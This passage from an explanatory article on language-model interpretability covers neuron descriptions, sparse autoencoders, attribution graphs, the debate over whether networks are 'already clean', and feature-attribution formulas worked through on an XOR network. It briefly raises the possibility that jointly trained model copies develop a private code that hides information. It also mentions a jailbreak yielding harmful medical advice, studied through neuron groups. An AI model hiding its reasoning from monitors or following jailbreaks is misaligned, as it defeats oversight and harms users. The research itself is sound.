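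They then tested whether the neurons have the effects that their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 again. They found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer in this way.

The descriptions hardly helped to find the groups of neurons that had effects. On tasks such as changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital, changing the neurons with the best-scoring relevant descriptions had about the same effect as changing random ones. Only the descriptions about numbers did better. Influential groups did exist, because choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked much better on every task.

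A description can be accurate even if its neuron can't change an answer alone. For example, "activates on years" could be true of one neuron among hundreds that together represent the year. The group results are more damaging, because someone who wanted to edit how the model handles verbs could have used the descriptions to choose neurons and done no better than by choosing at random.

Some of the trouble comes from vague wording. Over 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that programs would be more precise, and later researchers used them to describe attention heads.

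### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single phrase describes them accurately. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the best-known case, described by Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image network responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A description of a polysemantic neuron written from its top five passages will probably cover only what the neuron responds to most strongly, or be so general ("various nouns") that it predicts little.

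The usual explanation is superposition. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons and lets the combinations overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, A, B and C:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, but the pair of activations still identifies the concept if only one is present. If A and B occur together, the activations are the same as for C. This works well when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together.

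One remedy is to write several descriptions for each neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this with language-model agents. They separate a neuron's activating passages by meaning and revise each description after checking it against the neuron's activations. On three open models, these descriptions predicted activations better than those written in a single pass.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the field chose a different remedy. Because concepts may correspond to combinations of neurons, researchers stopped describing single neurons and began describing combinations. A sparse autoencoder finds these combinations. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes it as essentially a two-layer network with a penalty that keeps most of its hidden units at zero. Each hidden unit represents one learned feature.

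For a list of activations a, a common form of sparse autoencoder first computes how active each of its m features is, and then rebuilds the list from them:

fᵢ = relu(wᵢ·a + bᵢ)

a′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, with its length fixed at 1, and c is a constant. Training on a large number of recorded activations adjusts all these quantities to make the following sum as small as possible:

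‖a − a′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second part is a penalty on active features, weighted by the number λ, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each list of activations from only a few features.

In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions for A, B and C. When both neurons have an activation of 1, it can rebuild the pair exactly from C alone, with a penalty of √2λ ≈ 1.41λ, or from A and B together, with a penalty of 2λ. It will use C because the penalty is smaller. This is usually correct, but it is wrong when A and B occur together.

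In practice, autoencoders have many more features than the numbers they rebuild. One widely used set for Llama-3.1-8B rebuilds the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream after each layer as a combination of about 131,000 possible features. Researchers describe these features the same way they describe neurons. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, have a language model write a description, and score how well the description predicts the feature's activity.

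The features often look easier to interpret than neurons, but they have their own problems. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so part of what the model computes has no description. A feature for one concept may split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. A general feature may also fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for "words beginning with S" may not activate on "snake". The problem with random networks that Méloux and colleagues raised also applies to these features.

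More recently, researchers have questioned whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which means roughly that it takes no more neurons than features to account for a piece of behaviour. The main promise of autoencoders was to replace many hard-to-interpret neurons with a few clear features. If only a few neurons are relevant anyway, the remaining question is whether people can describe them.

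### What activates a neuron and what it adds

All the descriptions so far cover what makes a neuron or feature activate, but not what effect it has. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "activates on full stops" is correct in both cases.

The effect of a neuron is simple in form. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

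contribution = activation × w

In the XOR network, w is a single number, 1 for h₁ and −2 for h₂. We can describe h₂ by what activates it ("both inputs are on") or by its effect on the output ("lowers the output by twice its activation"), but neither description can be worked out from the other.

Researchers can find out what w does in a language model without running any text, by comparing it with the vectors that the model uses to choose its next token. This gives a list of the tokens that the neuron makes more or less likely. They can also raise the neuron's activation artificially and see how the model's text changes. Researchers should use inputs to test a description of what activates a neuron, and outputs to test a description of what the neuron adds, because a description can easily pass one test and fail the other.

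The distinction matters a great deal for polysemantic neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the New Testament, but in both cases the neuron promotes the output "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

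This neuron also illustrates a complication in newer models. Instead of applying ReLU to one weighted sum, a neuron in Llama multiplies two:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when g·x is well below zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron with an open gate can have a large negative activation, which adds the opposite of its vector. Neuron 2760 has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it produces "John" by adding −w. Somebody who collected only the passages with the highest activations would miss the passages where it does this.

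Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So a neuron that seems to have several meanings may often have one effect that is useful in several contexts. But to predict neuron 2760, a person who knows that it adds "John" still has to know when it will do so, and "when the next word should be John" is only a guess until somebody tests it on other uses of the name.

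### Descriptions based on experiments

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of description. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses only a fraction of its neurons on each token. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections instead of by the topic of the text. Most neurons had either one such group, which they call a mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

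AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons. According to one description, a neuron activates on the percent sign in "the 1%" in writing about wealth inequality, and passes its output to neurons related to social class. This is far more specific than a description such as "mentions of percentages".

Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a model used only a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time.

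The simulation test is more demanding. They switched the neuron off, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text, and then put back activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description. We can write the result as a fraction:

recovery = (damage that the predicted activations repair) / (most damage that could be repaired)

The average was 73%. Unlike correlation, this measure gives more weight to tokens where the neuron matters to the model. It applies only to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, so the descriptions don't cover weaker ones. But switching off the weakest activations worsens the model only slightly.

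Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new passages, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that captured only accidental similarities between the top passages would be unlikely to produce this result, so it is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons.

These results are much better than those for GPT-2, but the numbers are not directly comparable. Bills and colleagues reported correlations for every neuron in an older model, while Tigges and colleagues reported accuracy and repaired damage for strong activations in a newer one. Good descriptions of single neurons also don't settle whether networks are "already clean". Cammarata argues that they are, and inneratom-ai (2026) disputes this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

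### What random text leaves untested

The 95% result is the easiest of the three to overrate. Random passages usually have nothing to do with a neuron's subject, so even a vague description is enough to reject them.

Suppose somebody had described the neuron for "the 1%" simply as "percent signs". Assume for illustration that one passage in 100 contains a percent sign, and that one in 20 of those is about wealth inequality and activates the neuron. In a test with 1,000 activating passages and 1,000 random ones, this vague description would correctly classify all the activating passages and misclassify roughly 10 of the random ones, for an accuracy of about 99.5%. But among 200,000 ordinary passages, 2,000 would fit the description and only 100 of those would activate the neuron, so the description would be wrong about 19 out of every 20 passages it picked out.

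EleutherAI, a research group that develops such tests, says that random counterexamples are a weak test of a description's precision, and that the problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. The remedy is to include near misses, which for this neuron could be passages about 1% milk, a 1% rise in prices, or the richest tenth of the population. Researchers can collect passages that activate similar features or, as Huang and colleagues did, generate sentences from the description.

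The newly written passages don't fill this gap, because they show only that some text fitting the description activates the neuron. EleutherAI describes a related weakness of tests in which a model writes the examples. If a feature responds to "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", the model may write only sentences with "don't", and the test wouldn't reveal that the description had missed "won't".

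Descriptions that are too broad can still give a rough overview of a model's neurons. They are a bigger problem for someone setting up an alarm that goes off when, say, a neuron for forged documents activates, who needs to know what else activates that neuron.

### Models that put their own activations into words

In the procedures above, one model studies another from outside. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues instead trained models to describe their own internals. They took learned features of Llama-3.1-8B that already had descriptions, fed each feature's direction into a copy of the model in the place where a word's vector normally goes, and trained the copy to produce the description. The copy could then describe features it had not been trained on, without seeing any passages that activate them.

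They tested it on 1,550 such features. A language model judged how closely each new description matched the existing one, and a simulator predicted activations as in the standard procedure:

| Source of the description | Similarity to existing description (0–100) | Correlation with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on its own features | 76.2 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained on the smaller model's features | 74.1 | 0.45 |
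| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 0.36 |
| Existing description | 100 | 0.43 |

The trained model did far better than borrowing the description of the nearest known feature, so it had learned more than a lookup. Its descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the existing descriptions it had learned from. Those existing descriptions reached a correlation of only 0.43, which shows that the usual labels fit learned features only roughly.

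A model's advantage in explaining its own internals seems to come from having similar vectors, not from anything resembling human introspection. On held-out features, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B, after extra training to translate between the two models' vectors. The difference was clearer with whole residual-stream vectors instead of single features, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 and the larger model 0.34. But the older Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 0.49. Li and colleagues also found a link between the advantage and vector similarity across models, though they conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own internals.

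A model trained this way is also only as reliable as its training examples, which come from the standard procedure. If the existing descriptions are too broad, the model learns to write overly broad descriptions, and the similarity test gives them high scores.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together without using existing descriptions. One copy turns a vector from the residual stream into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The better the rebuilt vector matches the original, the more training reinforces the text that led to it. This works like a sparse autoencoder with a passage of English in place of the list of features.

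The resulting text is a local explanation because it describes the model's state at one point in one passage, whereas a neuron description is meant to hold wherever the neuron activates. Training rewards the text only for helping to rebuild the vector, not for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, or the text could include false details that don't make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts still became more informative during training in three Claude models, for instance about a user's occupation where the context implied it. Because a text can score well without being true, it still needs to be checked with other methods, as they did in their case studies.

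## Do descriptions of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole model?

Both neurons in the XOR network have accurate descriptions: h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ activates only when both are on. Someone who knew only these two sentences still couldn't tell what the network computes, because the output also depends on the weight that the last layer gives to h₂:

| Weight on h₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | What the network computes |
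|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | whether at least one input is on |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | how many inputs are on |

The neurons activate identically in all three networks, which differ only in the weight. Which neurons matter also depends on the input. For the input 1, 0, the whole output comes from h₁. For 1, 1, the neurons contribute 2 and −2, so both matter even though the output is 0.

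A description of what h₂ adds to the output would include the weight. In a deeper network, though, most neurons affect the answer partly through later neurons, so their effect depends on what those neurons do. To explain one answer from a language model, researchers have to find the neurons that matter for it, trace the connections between them, and work out how their effects add up or cancel.

### From neurons to a graph

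A circuit is a small part of a network, including its connections, that accounts for a particular behaviour. An attribution graph shows the circuit for a single prompt. In work first released in November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research group Transluce built these graphs from neurons. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

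They first choose a number to explain, here the sum of the model's five highest logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They then run the model on the prompt and hold its nonlinear steps fixed at the values they took. A ReLU neuron, for example, becomes a plain multiplication by 1 or 0, and the attention weights become constants. (Llama's neurons still multiply two weighted sums, so the method gives each sum half the credit.) It is then easy to compute how much each neuron contributed:

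score = activation × (change in the output per unit of activation)

They keep every neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of the total. The same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two nodes. A similar calculation gives the connections by measuring how much each earlier neuron contributed to each later one. Finally, a person groups the neurons with similar roles and names the groups.

For the input (1, 1), the XOR network's graph has scores of 2 for h₁ and −2 for h₂. Each input contributes 1 to the output through h₁ and −2 through h₂, and the bias of h₂ contributes 2, for a total of 0. For (1, 0), h₂ is off, so it drops out of the graph. An attribution graph is therefore a local explanation, even when the descriptions of its neurons hold for many prompts.

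A graph made with the attention weights held fixed doesn't explain how the model computed those weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", for example, the graph could show that information from "chicken" reached "it", but not why the model attended to "chicken" instead of "road".

Graphs built from learned features leave out something else. When researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. The imitation is never exact, so the graph needs an error term to make the sums come out right:

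layer's real output = contributions of the learned features + error term

An error term has a score and connections like any other node, but no description, because it is whatever the features missed. A graph of neurons doesn't need error terms, since the neurons together are the MLP layer. The graph still omits the neurons below the cutoff, but anyone can look those up.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

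To test a circuit, researchers keep its neurons as they are and set all the others to their average activations. If m measures the behaviour, the result is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with every neuron averaged) / (m in the full model − m with every neuron averaged)

A value of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. Researchers also do the reverse, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. They call this result completeness, and it should be close to 0.

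These ratios can be negative or greater than 1 when neurons cancel each other. Over the four on/off inputs, the XOR network's neurons h₁ and h₂ have average activations of 1 and ¼, and setting both to their averages gives an output of 0.5. For the input 1, 1, keeping only h₁ moves the output to 1.5, further from the correct 0, so its faithfulness is −2. Keeping only h₂ moves the output to −1, a faithfulness of 3, so neither neuron explains part of the answer by itself.

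Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Harder sentences have another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Circuits of about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B achieved nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller, even though they could include the error term as a node.

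Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used an MLP layer's outputs, each of which mixes all the hidden units. Circuits made from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from the hidden units. The rest of the improvement came from a newer method of scoring the neurons, which also needs only one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

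The figure of 200 neurons is less impressive than it sounds, because attention keeps working normally during the test and the sentences follow four fixed templates. There are also far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, and no person could read a diagram with that many connections.

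For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons above the cutoff, after excluding 12 by hand. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A diagram built from neurons chosen for their sensible descriptions is likely to look sensible, so changing the groups' activations gives better evidence. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. The "state" group was the only one where these changes never affected the model's first choice, so its role remains unconfirmed, though its label is plausible.

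Even a single neuron could have a large effect. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". When Arora and colleagues scaled its activation, the model answered with the state instead of the capital in a majority of 50 questions about state capitals. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had found no task on which copying one neuron's activation from another sentence changed the answer in the expected way. The two tests differ, however, because Arora and colleagues scaled the activation instead of copying it, and chose the neuron for its influence on the output, not for its description.

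### Labelling the graphs automatically

Labelling one graph by hand can take one to two hours. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a program that labels graphs automatically. For each neuron, the program records which words of the prompt drove its activation and which possible next tokens it made more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects and has language models write and score the labels.

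For the input 1, 1, h₁ and h₂ depend on the two inputs in the same proportions, so a program that compared only what activates them would group them together. But their effects on the output are opposite, and ADAG, which requires both kinds of similarity, gives such a pair a similarity of zero. It is also important to trace activations back through the whole prompt, because beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens no longer explain a neuron's activation well.

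When language models labeled the groups that people had identified for the capitals questions, their labels predicted the relevant input words about as well as human labels did, with mean correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted the effects on the output better, at 0.81 against 0.65. The grouping itself is less reliable. ADAG's groups scored only 0.07 when it formed 16 of them and 0.19 when it formed 64, on a common measure of how distinct groups are that runs from −1 to 1. Someone must also choose the number of groups, so the boxes in such a diagram partly reflect that choice.

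A simpler method is to have a language model sort the nodes into groups based on their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini on graphs of learned features from the small model Gemma-2-2B, at a cost of 3 to 61 cents per graph. For 97 of 100 two-step questions, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas in a question about Dallas. But it was also given the question and could presumably have inferred the intermediate step from that alone, so a plausible label is weak evidence of what a group does. Stronger evidence is that suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, as their labels would suggest.

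Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had another model pick out ten for people to inspect. Two were interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text hadn't mentioned water, but features for rivers were active, and the model went on to complete the name of a river. Automatic labelling seems most useful for this kind of search, where a person checks the few results that look promising. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture what the model was doing.

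### What a model loses when features replace its activations

The error terms can be large. Researchers can measure them by replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting just one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, so the model's predictions could get even worse.

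Published figures tended to look much better because researchers reported the share of loss the autoencoder recovered, compared with setting the layer's activations to zero. A model's loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct next token), so lower is better. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 10 with the activations set to zero, and 2.4 with the autoencoder inserted. The autoencoder then recovers (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95% of the loss. Yet a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability, and removing the last few tenths of loss is the most expensive part of building a good model.

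In reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but noted that converting loss into computing power is difficult. He guessed that autoencoders could still be useful tools. His guess is reasonable for someone who wants to find one relevant feature, but an autoencoder that loses so much of the model's ability is a poor starting point for a complete account of the model, unless later versions have closed most of the gap.

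### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that neurons can be understood directly, which would make these losses avoidable, and that the field abandoned neurons because it misread its early evidence. Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, the early image classifier that inspired much of the theory.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had an obvious meaning. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the large versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that neurons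 respond to several unrelated concepts because the network has too few neurons, since the small versions should then have had the most neurons of this kind.

He also re-examined the example that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a network seemed to spread a car feature over several neurons for dogs. The theory requires some later neuron to recover the car feature from that combination, and he found none that does. He argues that many of the remaining odd mixtures come from neurons that come to respond to more things step by step during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

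Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. His image experiments are stronger evidence, because they compare networks that differ in one respect and depend less on judgement.

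### Evidence from switching neurons off

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs the weak activations that their descriptions don't cover. The model divides each MLP layer into many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them on each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

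A rise of 2.9% is small but not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2.0, it would raise perplexity by about 6%. The test also left alone one shared expert in each layer, which the model uses on every token. According to inneratom-ai, counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. They also addressed two other objections to neurons. One was that the same vector might mean different things in different layers, which would make it impossible to compare neurons across the model. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This matters for circuits because a neuron's output may pass through many layers before another neuron uses it.

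The other objection was that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap largely confirmed this, finding that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a reader could make sense of the group. A fact in such a model is a sum of many small contributions, and a list of descriptions doesn't show how large each one is.

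Their findings also depend on the J-lens, the tool that translates a neuron's vector into words. It averages the effect of a small change in a layer's activations over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and that discarding the noisiest groups reveals a model's intermediate steps more reliably. Noise could have hidden a second concept in some neurons, or suggested one that wasn't there.

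### Larger models need more neurons per token

The figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, they allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token. In the four families of models without experts, the results were:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
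|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so someone who wants to account for a single token still has far more neurons to read.

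These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit explains one choice, between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything the model predicts about the next token. The agreement study also selected neurons by how much they contributed to the choice, while the other study selected them by how strongly they activated. Descriptions are thus much closer to explaining a narrow behaviour than to explaining the whole model. If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B also held for the largest Gemma 3 model, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 of the neurons needed on each token would have no known function.

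inneratom-ai also found a reason for caution about models with experts. Their neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But each expert sees only the tokens that a component called the router sends it. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary grouping method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness there comes from the sorting, though nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied.

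### Objections and replies

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said the basic problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the outlook for interpretability in a major way.

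Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts made his remark before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their measurements, so "a hunch" is a less fair description now. His other point still holds, because none of these measurements shows how hundreds of thousands of contributions combine into an answer. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% needn't conflict, because they describe different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job he can name, and by that measure the XOR network was fully understood before anyone looked at the weight of −2. Hilton's figure concerns the inner workings as a whole, which have no agreed unit of measurement, so it is better read as a judgement than a statistic.

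In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also asks which documents Goodfire used, since an account of a model is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models, for example, matched the originals on familiar inputs but diverged on new ones. testingthewaters proposes tests that include random nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. ADAG has produced one encouraging result on jailbreaks. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that produces harmful medical advice, and changing their activations changed the model's behaviour.

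## How do feature attributions score the parts of an input, and when do they mislead?

An attribution graph scores each important neuron by its share in one output. Feature attribution applies much the same arithmetic to the input, to show which words of a prompt, or which entries in a loan application, an answer depended on. Several formulas exist, and they can give different scores for the same input to the same network even when calculated correctly.

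### Four formulas

Let f be the network, x the input and b the baseline, for example an input with everything switched off.

The gradient is the slope of the output when one part of the input changes very slightly:

gradient score of i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, at x

Removal sets one part back to its baseline value and leaves the rest alone:

removal score of i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Integrated gradients takes the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies it by the distance that part i covers:

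integrated gradients score of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. One starts from the baseline, switches the parts to their actual values one after another, and notes how much the output changes when it is part i's turn. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

Shapley score of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

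Here n is the number of parts, S runs over all sets of the other parts, |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S have their actual values. With 20 parts there are more than a million combinations, so programs such as SHAP estimate the average from a sample of them. They usually also average over many baselines from the training data.

### The four formulas on the XOR network

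When the XOR network receives the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons are on, so the output near this point is 2 − x₁ − x₂ and the gradient is −1 for each input. Removal also gives each input a score of −1, because setting either one to its baseline value of 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The slope for each input is 1 until they reach one half and −1 after that, so the average is 0. The Shapley values are also 0, because the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1, the second lowers it back to 0, and each input comes first in half of the orders.

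A network that always outputs 0, whatever its inputs are, also has Shapley values of 0. At this input, then, neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients can distinguish XOR from a network that ignores its inputs. Gradients and removal have the same weakness with the network that computes whether at least one input is on, which has a weight of −1 on h₂:

| Network | Gradient | Removal | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
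|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one input is on | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the score of x₁, and x₂ has the same score. For "at least one input is on", either input is enough by itself, so removing one doesn't change the output.

The methods disagree because they treat interactions differently. For inputs of 0 or 1, XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and the last term depends on both inputs together. Removal assigns the whole −2 to each input, so each scores 1 − 2 = −1. The scores add up to −2, although the output at 1, 1 is the same as at the baseline. Shapley values split the −2 equally, so each input scores 1 − 1 = 0. These scores have the correct sum, but they make it look as if neither input affects the output.

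Two inputs may each raise the output alone but cancel each other out when both are present. Describing this takes a third score for the pair, in addition to one for each input. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more words.

Both −1 and 0 are correct, but they measure different things. A person who wants to know what happens if x₁ is switched off now needs −1. The Shapley value, 0, is the average effect of adding x₁ while building up the input from nothing, which is less natural to want to know. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1, integrated gradients gives each input −0.5.

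### LIME's local fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) builds a small surrogate around a single input. As *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes it, LIME makes many copies of the input with randomly changed features, weights each copy by how close it is to the original, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs on these copies:

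explanation of f(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the error of g on the copies, π is the set of weights on those copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. When g is linear, its coefficients are the attribution scores.

The weights can decide the result. Suppose the copies of 1, 1 are the four on/off inputs. Give the original a weight of 1, the two copies with one input off a weight of w, and the copy with both off a weight of w². Leaving out the penalty, the best linear fit gives each input the coefficient

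(w − 1) / (w + 1)

If all copies count equally (w = 1), the coefficient is 0, as with Shapley values. If w is ¼, the coefficient is −0.6, and as w approaches 0, it approaches −1, the score from single removal. Nothing about the network determines which w is right. The copies are also random, so two runs of LIME on the same input can produce noticeably different scores.

Unlike Shapley values, LIME lets its user check how well the explanation fits the network's output. With w = 1, the fitted model predicts 0.5 for all four inputs, so it explains none of the variation in the output. This is a clear sign that the two zeros should not be trusted.

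### Scores that add up can still be uninformative

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that feature attributions can mislead in many cases besides XOR. The theorem concerns questions about how a network behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. It has four premises, two about the scoring method and two about the setting.

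The method must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output over the baseline. It must also be linear, which means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. It usually does, since a black image is far from any photograph. Finally, the class of possible networks must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

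Now suppose somebody sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let p be the chance of a correct decision for the least favourable network whose output rises, and q the same for the least favourable network whose output falls. The theorem states that

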